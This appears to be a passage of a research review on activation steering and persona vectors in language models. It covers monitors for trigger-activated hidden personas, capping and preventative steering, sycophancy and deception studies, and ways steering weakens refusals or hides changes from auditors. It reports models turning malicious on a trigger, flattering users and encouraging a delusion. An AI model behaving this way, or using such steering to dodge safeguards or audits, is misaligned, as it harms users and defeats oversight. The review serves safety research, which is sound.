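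A monitor also has to work on models that misbehave only in certain circumstances. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B to switch persona when a trigger, such as a rare word, appeared in the prompt. For each trait (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), they used 500 examples with the trigger and bad behaviour, and 500 with neither. When the trigger was present, the score for the trained trait rose sharply, while scores for the other traits stayed low. Trait scores stayed near the baseline when it was absent.

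Su and colleagues then measured projections onto an evil direction in the Qwen model. These also stayed near the baseline until the trigger appeared, and responses with higher projections were more evil. Testing the projection on any number of ordinary prompts before release would therefore have missed the hidden persona. Checking it on every response after release could have caught the persona the first time someone used the trigger.

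But the experiment was a fairly easy test for a monitor. GPT-5 wrote the bad examples under an instruction to show overt malice, much like the persona prompts researchers use to extract an evil direction. A hidden persona that quietly sabotaged its work might raise the projection much less. Luikham's probes had a similar weakness, since those trained on instructed deception missed more of the spontaneous kind. Su and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational, so it doesn't show that the direction causes the switch.

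### Subtracting and capping

The simplest way to restrain a behaviour is to steer with a negative coefficient, which lowers every activation's projection onto the behaviour's direction by the same amount. For example, a reduction of 2 lowers the projection from 3 to 1 when the response is flattering, but it also lowers it from 0.5 to −1.5 when the response is neutral.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three ordinary chat models. The trait scores started between 4% and 34%, and strong steering brought them all below 6%. Suppressing hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B lowered coherence to 40%, but coherence stayed above 89% in every other case. Much of this kind of damage is probably avoidable, because subtraction changes even activations that showed no sign of the trait.

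Activation capping, from Lu and colleagues, changes an activation only when its projection is out of range:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 2. If the projection is 0.5, then h · v − τ is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and raises the projection to 2. If the projection is 3, the difference is positive, so the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. The method caps the distance from the Assistant by setting a floor for the projection. Replacing min with max sets a ceiling instead, which would suit a direction for flattery or malice.

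To choose τ, Lu and colleagues looked at projections from 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and most from other characters. Setting τ at the 25th percentile of these projections gave the best balance between safety and ability. They say this value is also roughly the average for ordinary Assistant responses, so capping probably alters many harmless responses too. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

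These settings cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get round the models' safeguards. Scores stayed about the same on four benchmarks for instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few improved slightly.

Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% cut roughly a quarter to a third would still produce harmful responses. The 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using the same prompts and benchmarks. The benchmarks also don't test fiction, which capping might make duller, because requests to write in a particular voice are among the things that move a model away from the Assistant.

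Capping also helped in conversations where nobody was trying to cause harm. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model told the user they weren't losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the model hedged appropriately and didn't encourage the delusion. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress. These examples are hand-picked, and a real user would have reacted to the new replies.

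Capping can interfere with monitoring, because any projection measured after the correction will fall within the allowed range. The monitor should therefore record the projection before the correction, along with how often and how far the cap moves it. Constant correction indicates a problem with the model even if all its answers look fine.

### Steering only when needed

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, whose honesty steering also helped in audits, tests two other ways to leave good activations alone. The researchers first trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest responses. Its decision boundary, m, serves as the threshold. A token whose projection is above m stays unchanged. Below m, one method moves the projection to a fixed target among the honest responses, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

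new projection = old projection + 2α(m − old projection)

With α = 1, this is a full reflection, so a projection one unit below the boundary ends up one unit above it. With α = 0.5, it lands exactly on the boundary, which is the same operation as activation capping. Here is what each method does when the boundary is 2 and the target is 4:

| Starting projection | Constant push of 3 | Cap | Move to target | Reflect |
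|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1.9 | 4.9 | 2 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, system prompts that told them to be dishonest with users or dismissive of their feelings. Constant, target and reflection steering all largely restored honesty and compassion, but their side effects differed. In Llama, constant steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, while reflection preserved them best. Constant steering also made the model repeat itself most in long conversations, and small changes to the layer or strength could ruin its results.

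When the aim was honesty, moving tokens to a target preserved ability in Qwen but not in Llama. In Llama, the activations for neutral prompts, such as general knowledge questions, lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the method moved many tokens unrelated to honesty all the way to the target. Reflection barely moves tokens near the boundary, as the second row of the table shows. The selectivity of a conditional method depends on its threshold, so a developer should check where ordinary activations fall relative to that threshold before using one.

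The same honesty direction worked in situations unlike those it came from. On MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty separately from accuracy, Llama's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target steering and 75.5% with reflection. In a social deduction game, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and 80% with reflection. Both improvements also appeared in Qwen.

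Another test is relevant to the objection that steering hides a behaviour without removing its cause. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had lowered a Llama model's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Target steering, using the direction from the model before that fine-tuning, raised it to 79.4%. This is far above the original score, so the steering evidently added a strong push towards honesty that more than offset the effects of the fine-tuning. The steering left the altered weights in place, so the dishonesty would presumably return if someone switched it off.

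### Sceptical personas

Steering vectors built for other traits can also reduce an unwanted one. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy with ready-made vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, which achieved much of the effect of a vector built to target sycophancy. In Gemma 2 27B, the skeptic vector lowered the share of sycophantic answers by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.9 points from the targeted vector.

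Vectors for agreeable characters (a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator) didn't reliably increase sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues measured sycophancy as the logarithm of the ratio of the sycophantic answer's probability to the honest answer's. In Gemma, the sceptical roles lowered this measure by about 0.5 to 0.7, which cuts the typical odds of a sycophantic answer by 40% to 50%. The agreeable roles raised it by an average of only 0.03, which increases the odds by about 3%.

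In their abstract for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kelkar and colleagues concluded that sycophancy is better understood as a property of a persona than as a single steerable direction. The two groups of roles did not have roughly equal and opposite effects, as they should have if sycophancy were a single line from scepticism to agreeableness. A character sceptical enough to question claims will disagree with users more, but a peacekeeper won't necessarily flatter them, because someone can try to calm an argument without believing either side.

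Their full paper is more cautious, partly because of the results from Qwen 3 32B, which was already so sycophantic that there was little room for an increase. The pacifist vector made it repeat the same phrase endlessly. For the other two agreeable roles, tuning resulted in steering away from the role, so those two roles didn't test the idea. Even random vectors reduced Qwen's sycophancy, by 0.76 on average, and the results for the sceptical roles weren't far outside the random range.

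The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes mainly from Gemma, and the way the vectors were made may explain part of the asymmetry. Each role vector is the average activation for the role minus the average for the default Assistant. If the Assistant is already agreeable, this subtraction removes much of the agreeableness from an agreeable character's vector, and what remains may represent something else about peacekeepers. A vector for an openly servile character would be a better test.

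A role's name is an unreliable guide to its vector's effect. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy in both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards these roles and Qwen away from them. A developer would need to test each vector on each model.

Sceptical steering might also make a model argue with everything. Kelkar and colleagues checked this in Qwen with eight true and eight false statements. The skeptic and judge vectors left all 16 answers factually correct, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. Another problem appeared in one Gemma example, where a user presented a philosophical position and the steered model said that it must respectfully disagree, but its choice in the multiple-choice version of the question didn't change.

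### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Steering a deployed model requires an intervention in every conversation. Chen and colleagues proposed an alternative, preventative steering, which researchers use only during fine-tuning. Counterintuitively, they add the direction for the unwanted trait, just as they would to elicit it.

Suppose the training text is full of malice, and the model predicts it best when its projection onto the evil direction is 4. The model's own projection starts at 0, so ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until it reached 4. If the added vector contributes 3, the weights only need to contribute 1. If the vector contributes 6, the total is too high, and training moves the model's own projection towards −2. When the researcher then removes the vector, the model's projection is 1 or −2 instead of 4.

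In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this account. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on evil responses, which gave it an evil score of 91.7 out of 100. With preventative steering, the score was 33.3 at their default strength of 2 and 2.8 at a strength of 9. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

They also measured the gradient, which shows how training would move each activation to predict the text better. It pointed slightly towards evil without steering and slightly away with it. After training, the protected model's projection onto the evil direction was 7.0 lower than the original model's, while the unprotected model's was 5.7 higher. This matches the case where the vector supplies too much of the trait. Prediction errors were smallest at a steering strength of 0.75, but protection kept improving well beyond that, so the weights must be learning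 to oppose the trait, not just having less of it to learn.

Preventative steering can even weaken a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues started with a model they had made evil and trained it on more evil text. The model's final score was 61.0 points lower with preventative steering than without it. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, changed the score by only 0.7 points in the same test, though it did somewhat better with one fixed prompt than when they chose among three.

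Another of their experiments shows that blocking a single direction can fail. They removed the part of the gradient along the evil direction at every layer, without any steering. The model still became evil, scoring 89.6 compared with 90.0 after normal training. Training must have changed the weights in other ways that produced the behaviour, whether or not those changes also moved the activations along the evil direction. Only pushing the gradient away from evil stopped the model from learning it, with a score of 0.5.

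### Where preventative steering fails

Teaching a model new facts can make it more likely to invent others. Chen and Arditi, who helped develop persona vectors, tested preventative steering on this problem in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training reversed this increase but removed most of the new knowledge, with accuracy falling to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination to the same level and kept accuracy at 79%.

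Other researchers have had much less success with hallucination. In Grant and colleagues' tests, preventative steering lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Inoculation prompting reached 56.3 in the smaller model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* also found only partial protection at its highest strength. Without steering, fine-tuning had raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. These are the scores with steering:

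| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

One likely reason for the difference is that Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while the other two studies steered only one. Chen and Arditi also trained on true facts, with hallucination as a side effect, whereas the other two trained directly on responses that showed the trait. Preventative steering may work better when a trait is a side effect of training than when the training text demonstrates it.

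Stronger steering is better at keeping a model from learning unwanted behaviour, but it also blocks harmless traits. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil responses written entirely in capital letters. Without steering, 99.4% of its output was in capitals. Steering at the default strength removed most of the malice but also reduced the share in capitals to 50.8%.

Preventative steering can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.3% of a benchmark's harmful requests without steering against hallucination and 4.4% with it, although the steered model still hallucinated most of the time. The hallucination training data had weakened refusals, so the steering may mainly have prevented that damage. In Llama, preventative steering against sycophancy raised the share of harmful requests answered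 from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge and coherence scores hardly changed in either case, so they would not have revealed these shifts.

### Steering inside reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely. The usual method scores each answer relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

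If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Suppose a model resists a misleading user in only 2% of its answers. A group of eight answers then has an 85% chance of containing no good answer. If steering raises the rate of good answers to 30% in half of the group, that chance falls to 22%.

Zhang and colleagues use steering this way in VSPO. The model writes some answers with the vector added, some with it subtracted and some without steering. Each answer gets a reward for being correct and usually a second one that depends on how strongly the vector pushed towards the desired style. Training then makes the high-reward answers more likely from the unsteered model, so it no longer needs the vector.

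VSPO and preventative steering use a vector during training for opposite purposes. Preventative steering applies the vector while the weights change, so the weights learn less of the trait. VSPO uses the vector to help generate answers, then trains the model on them without it, which teaches the weights more of the trait. VSPO therefore steers towards the wanted behaviour, in this case independence from the user.

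Zhang and colleagues tested this on questions where the user insists on a wrong answer. VSPO raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 23.6% to 64.2% and made it agree with the misleading claim less often. Ordinary reinforcement learning already discourages sycophancy in this task by rewarding correct answers, but VSPO did better because it gave the model more good answers to learn from.

This method is more durable than subtracting a vector in every conversation, but the evidence for it is narrower. Most of the experiments used one model with four billion parameters, and the sycophancy test covered only questions with a known correct answer. It would be harder to score responses correctly when the sycophancy is something like praise for a bad poem. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the benefits may shrink if the vector is weak or doesn't lead to better answers. A single vector might also fix one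 kind of sycophancy and leave the others in models where sycophancy has several directions, as Baez and colleagues found in Llama.

### Does the behaviour stay away?

A trait can seem to be gone when the tests don't resemble the situations where it still appears. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) for three training methods meant to prevent emergent misalignment: mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they changed the questions to mention fishing or the sea, up to 8.7% of its answers to any given question were misaligned, including on topics unrelated to food.

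Further training on good examples had the same weakness. A model trained to write insecure code was still misaligned after training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, when a prompt contained cues from the coding data. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all measured misalignment with about 120 good examples, but their standard questions might have missed misbehaviour that depended on such cues.

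Dubiński and colleagues didn't test steering, but Grant and colleagues found signs of a similar effect. Most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when they tested protected models with a different system prompt from the one used in training. The behaviour was partly tied to the training context, so a test in a new context would make the protection look better than it was. Developers should therefore test protected models in settings that closely resemble the training data as well as in new ones.

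Activations might help identify the settings in which an unwanted behaviour is likely to return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts that brought back behaviour after inoculation prompting. Prompts that brought it back more strongly had activations closer to those from the training context, and this similarity predicted the effect better than comparing the text alone. A monitor could use it to flag risky prompts before the model answers, if the developer knows which training context to compare them with. That context would be difficult to identify for a trait picked up somewhere in pretraining.

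Later training can also bring a behaviour back. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them. The weight edits survived, but in some runs the original behaviour returned. The paper suggests that these models produced the behaviour without using the steered direction. Steering one of them again would be a useful test. If this no longer reduced the behaviour, the direction would have stopped controlling it.

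## What harm can the technique do?

Steering can do harm by accident or by design. A company might steer its chatbot to be friendlier and unknowingly make it more willing to answer dangerous questions. Someone else might steer a model to get those answers. Testing can catch the accidental harm. The scope for misuse depends mainly on who has access to a model's activations.

### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow task

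Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering can cause emergent misalignment, as narrow fine-tuning does. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and compared its activations with the original model's on the same coding requests. They then added the average difference to the original model and gave it 613 harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. Only one of the 16 categories, malware, was about code. As a control, they repeated the procedure with secure code. These are the shares of requests that received a harmful and coherent answer:

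| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original, steered with the insecure-code vector | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Original, steered with the secure-code vector | 0% | 0% |

The insecure-code vector produced harmful answers in all 16 categories. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate of harmful answers. The insecure-code procedure had a similar effect in five other models.

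Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more harmful than the fine-tuning it comes from. This is uncertain for Qwen3.5-27B, because the gap on StrongREJECT is only 3.5 points, which could easily be chance, and another run with apparently the same settings gave 33.6% instead of 23.3%. The gap is much clearer for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.6% after fine-tuning and 20.5% with steering. The steered models' harmful answers would also be easier to use, because they contained less stray code than the fine-tuned models' answers.

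The secure-code control suggests that the vector's content matters, not just the disturbance caused by adding a vector. But Cao and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have disturbed the model less. A random vector as long as the insecure-code one would be a stricter control.

Both benchmarks test whether a model complies with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment also includes malicious answers to innocent questions, and Cao and colleagues note that a model can give these while still refusing harmful requests. Their main result may therefore be a broad loss of refusals rather than a change of character. Wang and colleagues' steering of GPT-4o is better evidence for a change of character, because it produced malicious answers to ordinary questions.

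### Why earlier work found less spread

In 2025, the effects of steering had looked much less consistent. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested steering with random directions and with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder on 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Both kinds of direction weakened refusals somewhat. But the most harmful feature affected only 49 of the 100 requests, and a feature that worked in one category was often barely more likely than average to work in another. The 2026 conference version also lowered the reported rate of harmful answers under random steering from 2–27% to 1–13%.

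The source of the vectors could explain much of the difference. Cao and colleagues' vector comes from a model that was already answering many kinds of harmful requests, so it probably contains some of what caused the model to answer them. A random direction, or a feature for a harmless concept, may disrupt refusals differently for each request. Cao and colleagues also think it matters how the vectors are constructed, and cite 2025 work by Dunefsky and Cohan in which vectors that made a model write vulnerable code also led to harmful answers to unrelated questions.

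The two studies also measured spread differently. Cao and colleagues counted the categories a vector affected, while Korznikov and colleagues tested whether success in one category predicted success in another. Suppose a feature brings out harmful answers to a random 11% of requests, the average for the autoencoder features. With ten requests per category, it would affect about seven of the ten categories, even though its success in one would predict nothing about the others. Cao and colleagues' categories are larger, so a vector with an overall rate above 20% would probably reach all 16 by chance. The overall rate and the comparison with secure code are therefore better evidence than the number of categories.

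### Do persona vectors have the same effect?

Cao and colleagues' vectors come from fine-tuned models, not persona prompts, so their figures can't be applied directly to persona steering. *Delta-Crosscoder* found weak similarity between the two kinds of direction in a misaligned Qwen model, which suggests they may have little in common.

Vectors from persona prompts had small effects on refusals in *PERSONA*. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of a benchmark's harmful requests. Steering towards each of ten personality traits changed this rate by between −4.8 and +4.5 percentage points. Inventiveness caused the largest increase, and its opposite, a preference for routine, caused the largest decrease. *PERSONA* argues that the traits steering brings out most easily are the ones that endanger safety, but nervousness was easy to bring out and lowered the rate by 4.2 points.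 None of the ten traits was openly malicious, and the closest, self-interest, hardly appeared under steering. An evil vector might therefore have a much larger effect.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found larger effects in an audit of six models. Steering towards sycophancy or openness tended to weaken safeguards, while some other directions strengthened them. The damage increased with the vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction, and removing the overlapping part consistently reduced the damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that even a vector for conciseness can make a model comply with more harmful requests, and that a small correction to the vector reduces this effect.

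Persona vectors can therefore weaken refusals as a side effect, but it isn't clear that a vector for one narrow trait would weaken them as broadly as the insecure-code vector. A single safety test might also miss the problem. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* tested Qwen2.5-14B on three benchmarks after preventative steering against sycophancy. The harmfulness score stayed at 48% on one, fell from 67% to 61% on another and rose from 42% to 59% on the third.

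### Side effects on ordinary tasks

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random steering directions. Most of the variation was in whether the model became more elaborate or more terse.

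Some side effects are asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity can't predict this, because it is the same whichever behaviour comes first. Across all pairs, similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusals. This seems to conflict with the audit of six models, and may be partly because the studies used different vectors and models. It's also possible that removing the overlap helps even though its size is a poor guide to which vectors are dangerous. A low similarity therefore doesn't prove that a vector is safe.

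Ong and colleagues' forecasting method estimates how the effect of steering will spread through later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. For 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. The method could help a developer decide what to test first, but it is wrong too often to replace testing.

Wu and Henriksson measured how steering affects models' schoolwork. Three models answered ten short-answer science and English questions, written for grades 8 to 10, while steered towards or away from seven traits. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 0 to 1. Steering towards humour lowered the average score of the four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model by 0.420, and steering towards evil lowered the average score of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 0.443. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model showed no statistically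 significant changes.

The harm was greater in English than in science. In the smaller Qwen model, the average change was 0.261 for English and 0.070 for science, probably because interpretive questions leave more freedom in choosing evidence and arguments. Beyond changes in tone, some steered answers contained invented evidence, contradictions or the model's planning notes.

Wu and Henriksson then had each model grade 4,500 simulated student answers, with and without steering. Steering towards evil or rudeness tended to lower the marks, and steering towards good or optimism tended to raise them. The shifts were at most 0.03 in the Qwen models. In gpt-oss-20b, steering away from evil raised the average by 0.233, or about 0.7 of a mark on a question worth three.

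Within each model, the shift was about the same for all types of simulated student. Grading would still be unfair if students had graders with different personas. For example, a tutoring system that became warmer towards struggling students might also inflate their marks and hide the gaps in their knowledge. Wu and Henriksson recommend testing each grader persona on answers that people have already graded before using it, and using steering cautiously when the marks have serious consequences.

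### Who can misuse it?

Persona steering can weaken a model's refusals, and restoring the original persona state can bring them back, as Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*.

Steering a model requires access to its activations. Most customers of a commercial model can only send and receive text, so they can't steer it. *SYNC* and *Selective Steering* (2026) both mention this as a limit on misuse. The main risk is from people using open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter, and from developers, who control the internals of their own models.

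Some companies also offer steering as a service. Korznikov and colleagues used one such service to weaken a model's safeguards without access to the model's weights. Keeping a model's weights private is therefore not enough to protect its safeguards if customers can choose how to steer it.

Misuse by a developer could be hard for users to notice, since they see only the model's replies. A company could make its chatbot more flattering to keep people talking, or more agreeable when they consider a purchase. It could also do this with a system prompt, but a prompt may leak or the model may reveal it when asked, whereas a steering vector contains no text for the model to repeat.

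### Does steering add much to fine-tuning?

Arguably, steering gives a malicious user little that they didn't already have, because anyone who can steer an open-weight model can also fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards effectively, even with data that wasn't designed for that purpose. After training on the hallucination data in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, unsteered models complied with 61% to 91% of one benchmark's harmful requests, compared with 8% to 48% after training on the sycophancy data. *SYNC* similarly argues that its own method gives malicious users little new, because earlier researchers had already published the vectors it uses.

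*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), by contrast, argues that steering makes misuse easier because it needs no expensive training. A finished vector is also small enough to share easily. In Qwen3.5-27B, a vector for one layer has 5,120 numbers, which take up about 10 kilobytes at two bytes each.

But making a good vector can take a lot of work. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that a full search over layers and strengths takes around 10 hours of GPU time per trait. Persona prompts failed to produce an evil vector in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples, so the researchers took one from a fine-tuned version. Cao and colleagues also needed a fine-tuned model for each of their vectors. In these cases, steering saves training only for people who reuse the vector.

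The other argument for treating steering as a separate risk is that it leaves the weights unchanged. An auditor could confirm that a company is running the official version of a model, test that version and find nothing wrong, while the company adds a steering vector in the live service. *TopoSteer* (2026) points out that steering can be applied dynamically, so the company could also steer only some conversations. Cao and colleagues conclude that safety tests should cover any steering in use as well as the weights.

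Whether a steering vector is easier to hide than a fine-tuned copy matters only when someone is inspecting the model. A criminal running an open-weight model at home can hide either one just as easily. Steering therefore seems to add little to the risk of harmful text from open-weight models, except where a published vector saves someone the difficult work of extracting it. It adds more to the risk that a deployed model differs from the one that auditors tested. To reduce that risk, auditors could test the live service and require a record of every change to its activations.

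### What researchers publish and withhold

Researchers who study harmful personas have to produce objectionable text, and they disagree about what is safe to release. *SYNC* releases its prompts, vectors and code but not the steered outputs, which it describes as the only new objectionable text the work created. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* withholds its evil vector and the dataset behind it, and offers controlled access on request. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* releases code and data but not the harmful vectors. It argues that misuse requires expertise and access to activations, and reports no known large incident so far.

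Withholding outputs offers limited protection if the vectors and code are public, because a capable user can generate similar text. It still keeps the text away from casual readers and makes it less likely to end up in the training data of later models. Withholding a vector is more useful when the vector is hard to make, as with gpt-oss-20b, than when anyone could extract it with a few hundred responses. Withholding material also makes it harder for other researchers to check the results, so controlled access is a reasonable compromise.

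A vector that looks harmless may need as much care as a harmful one. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that reversing a direction that improves safety may make a model less safe. If researchers compute an evil vector by subtracting the activations for good responses from those for evil ones, changing its signs gives the "good" vector. Publishing only the good vector would therefore also reveal the evil one. Reversing a vector may work less well if it was computed by comparison with neutral responses instead.

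Other precautions concern release. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) makes its code release conditional on a safety review. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* redacts potentially harmful parts of its examples and recommends that practical systems also check a model's output after steering. *Selective Steering* favours open release, arguing that developers need to understand these weaknesses to build models that resist them.

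*TopoSteer* recommends that any release of code or vectors come with documentation of its intended use, limitations and misuse risks. Documentation won't stop someone who wants a malicious model, but it could prevent accidents. The documentation would be more useful if it included the vector's measured effects on refusals, truthfulness and ordinary tasks, along with the models and steering strengths tested. A developer who downloads a "friendly" vector could then see whether it also makes a model answer harmful requests more often.
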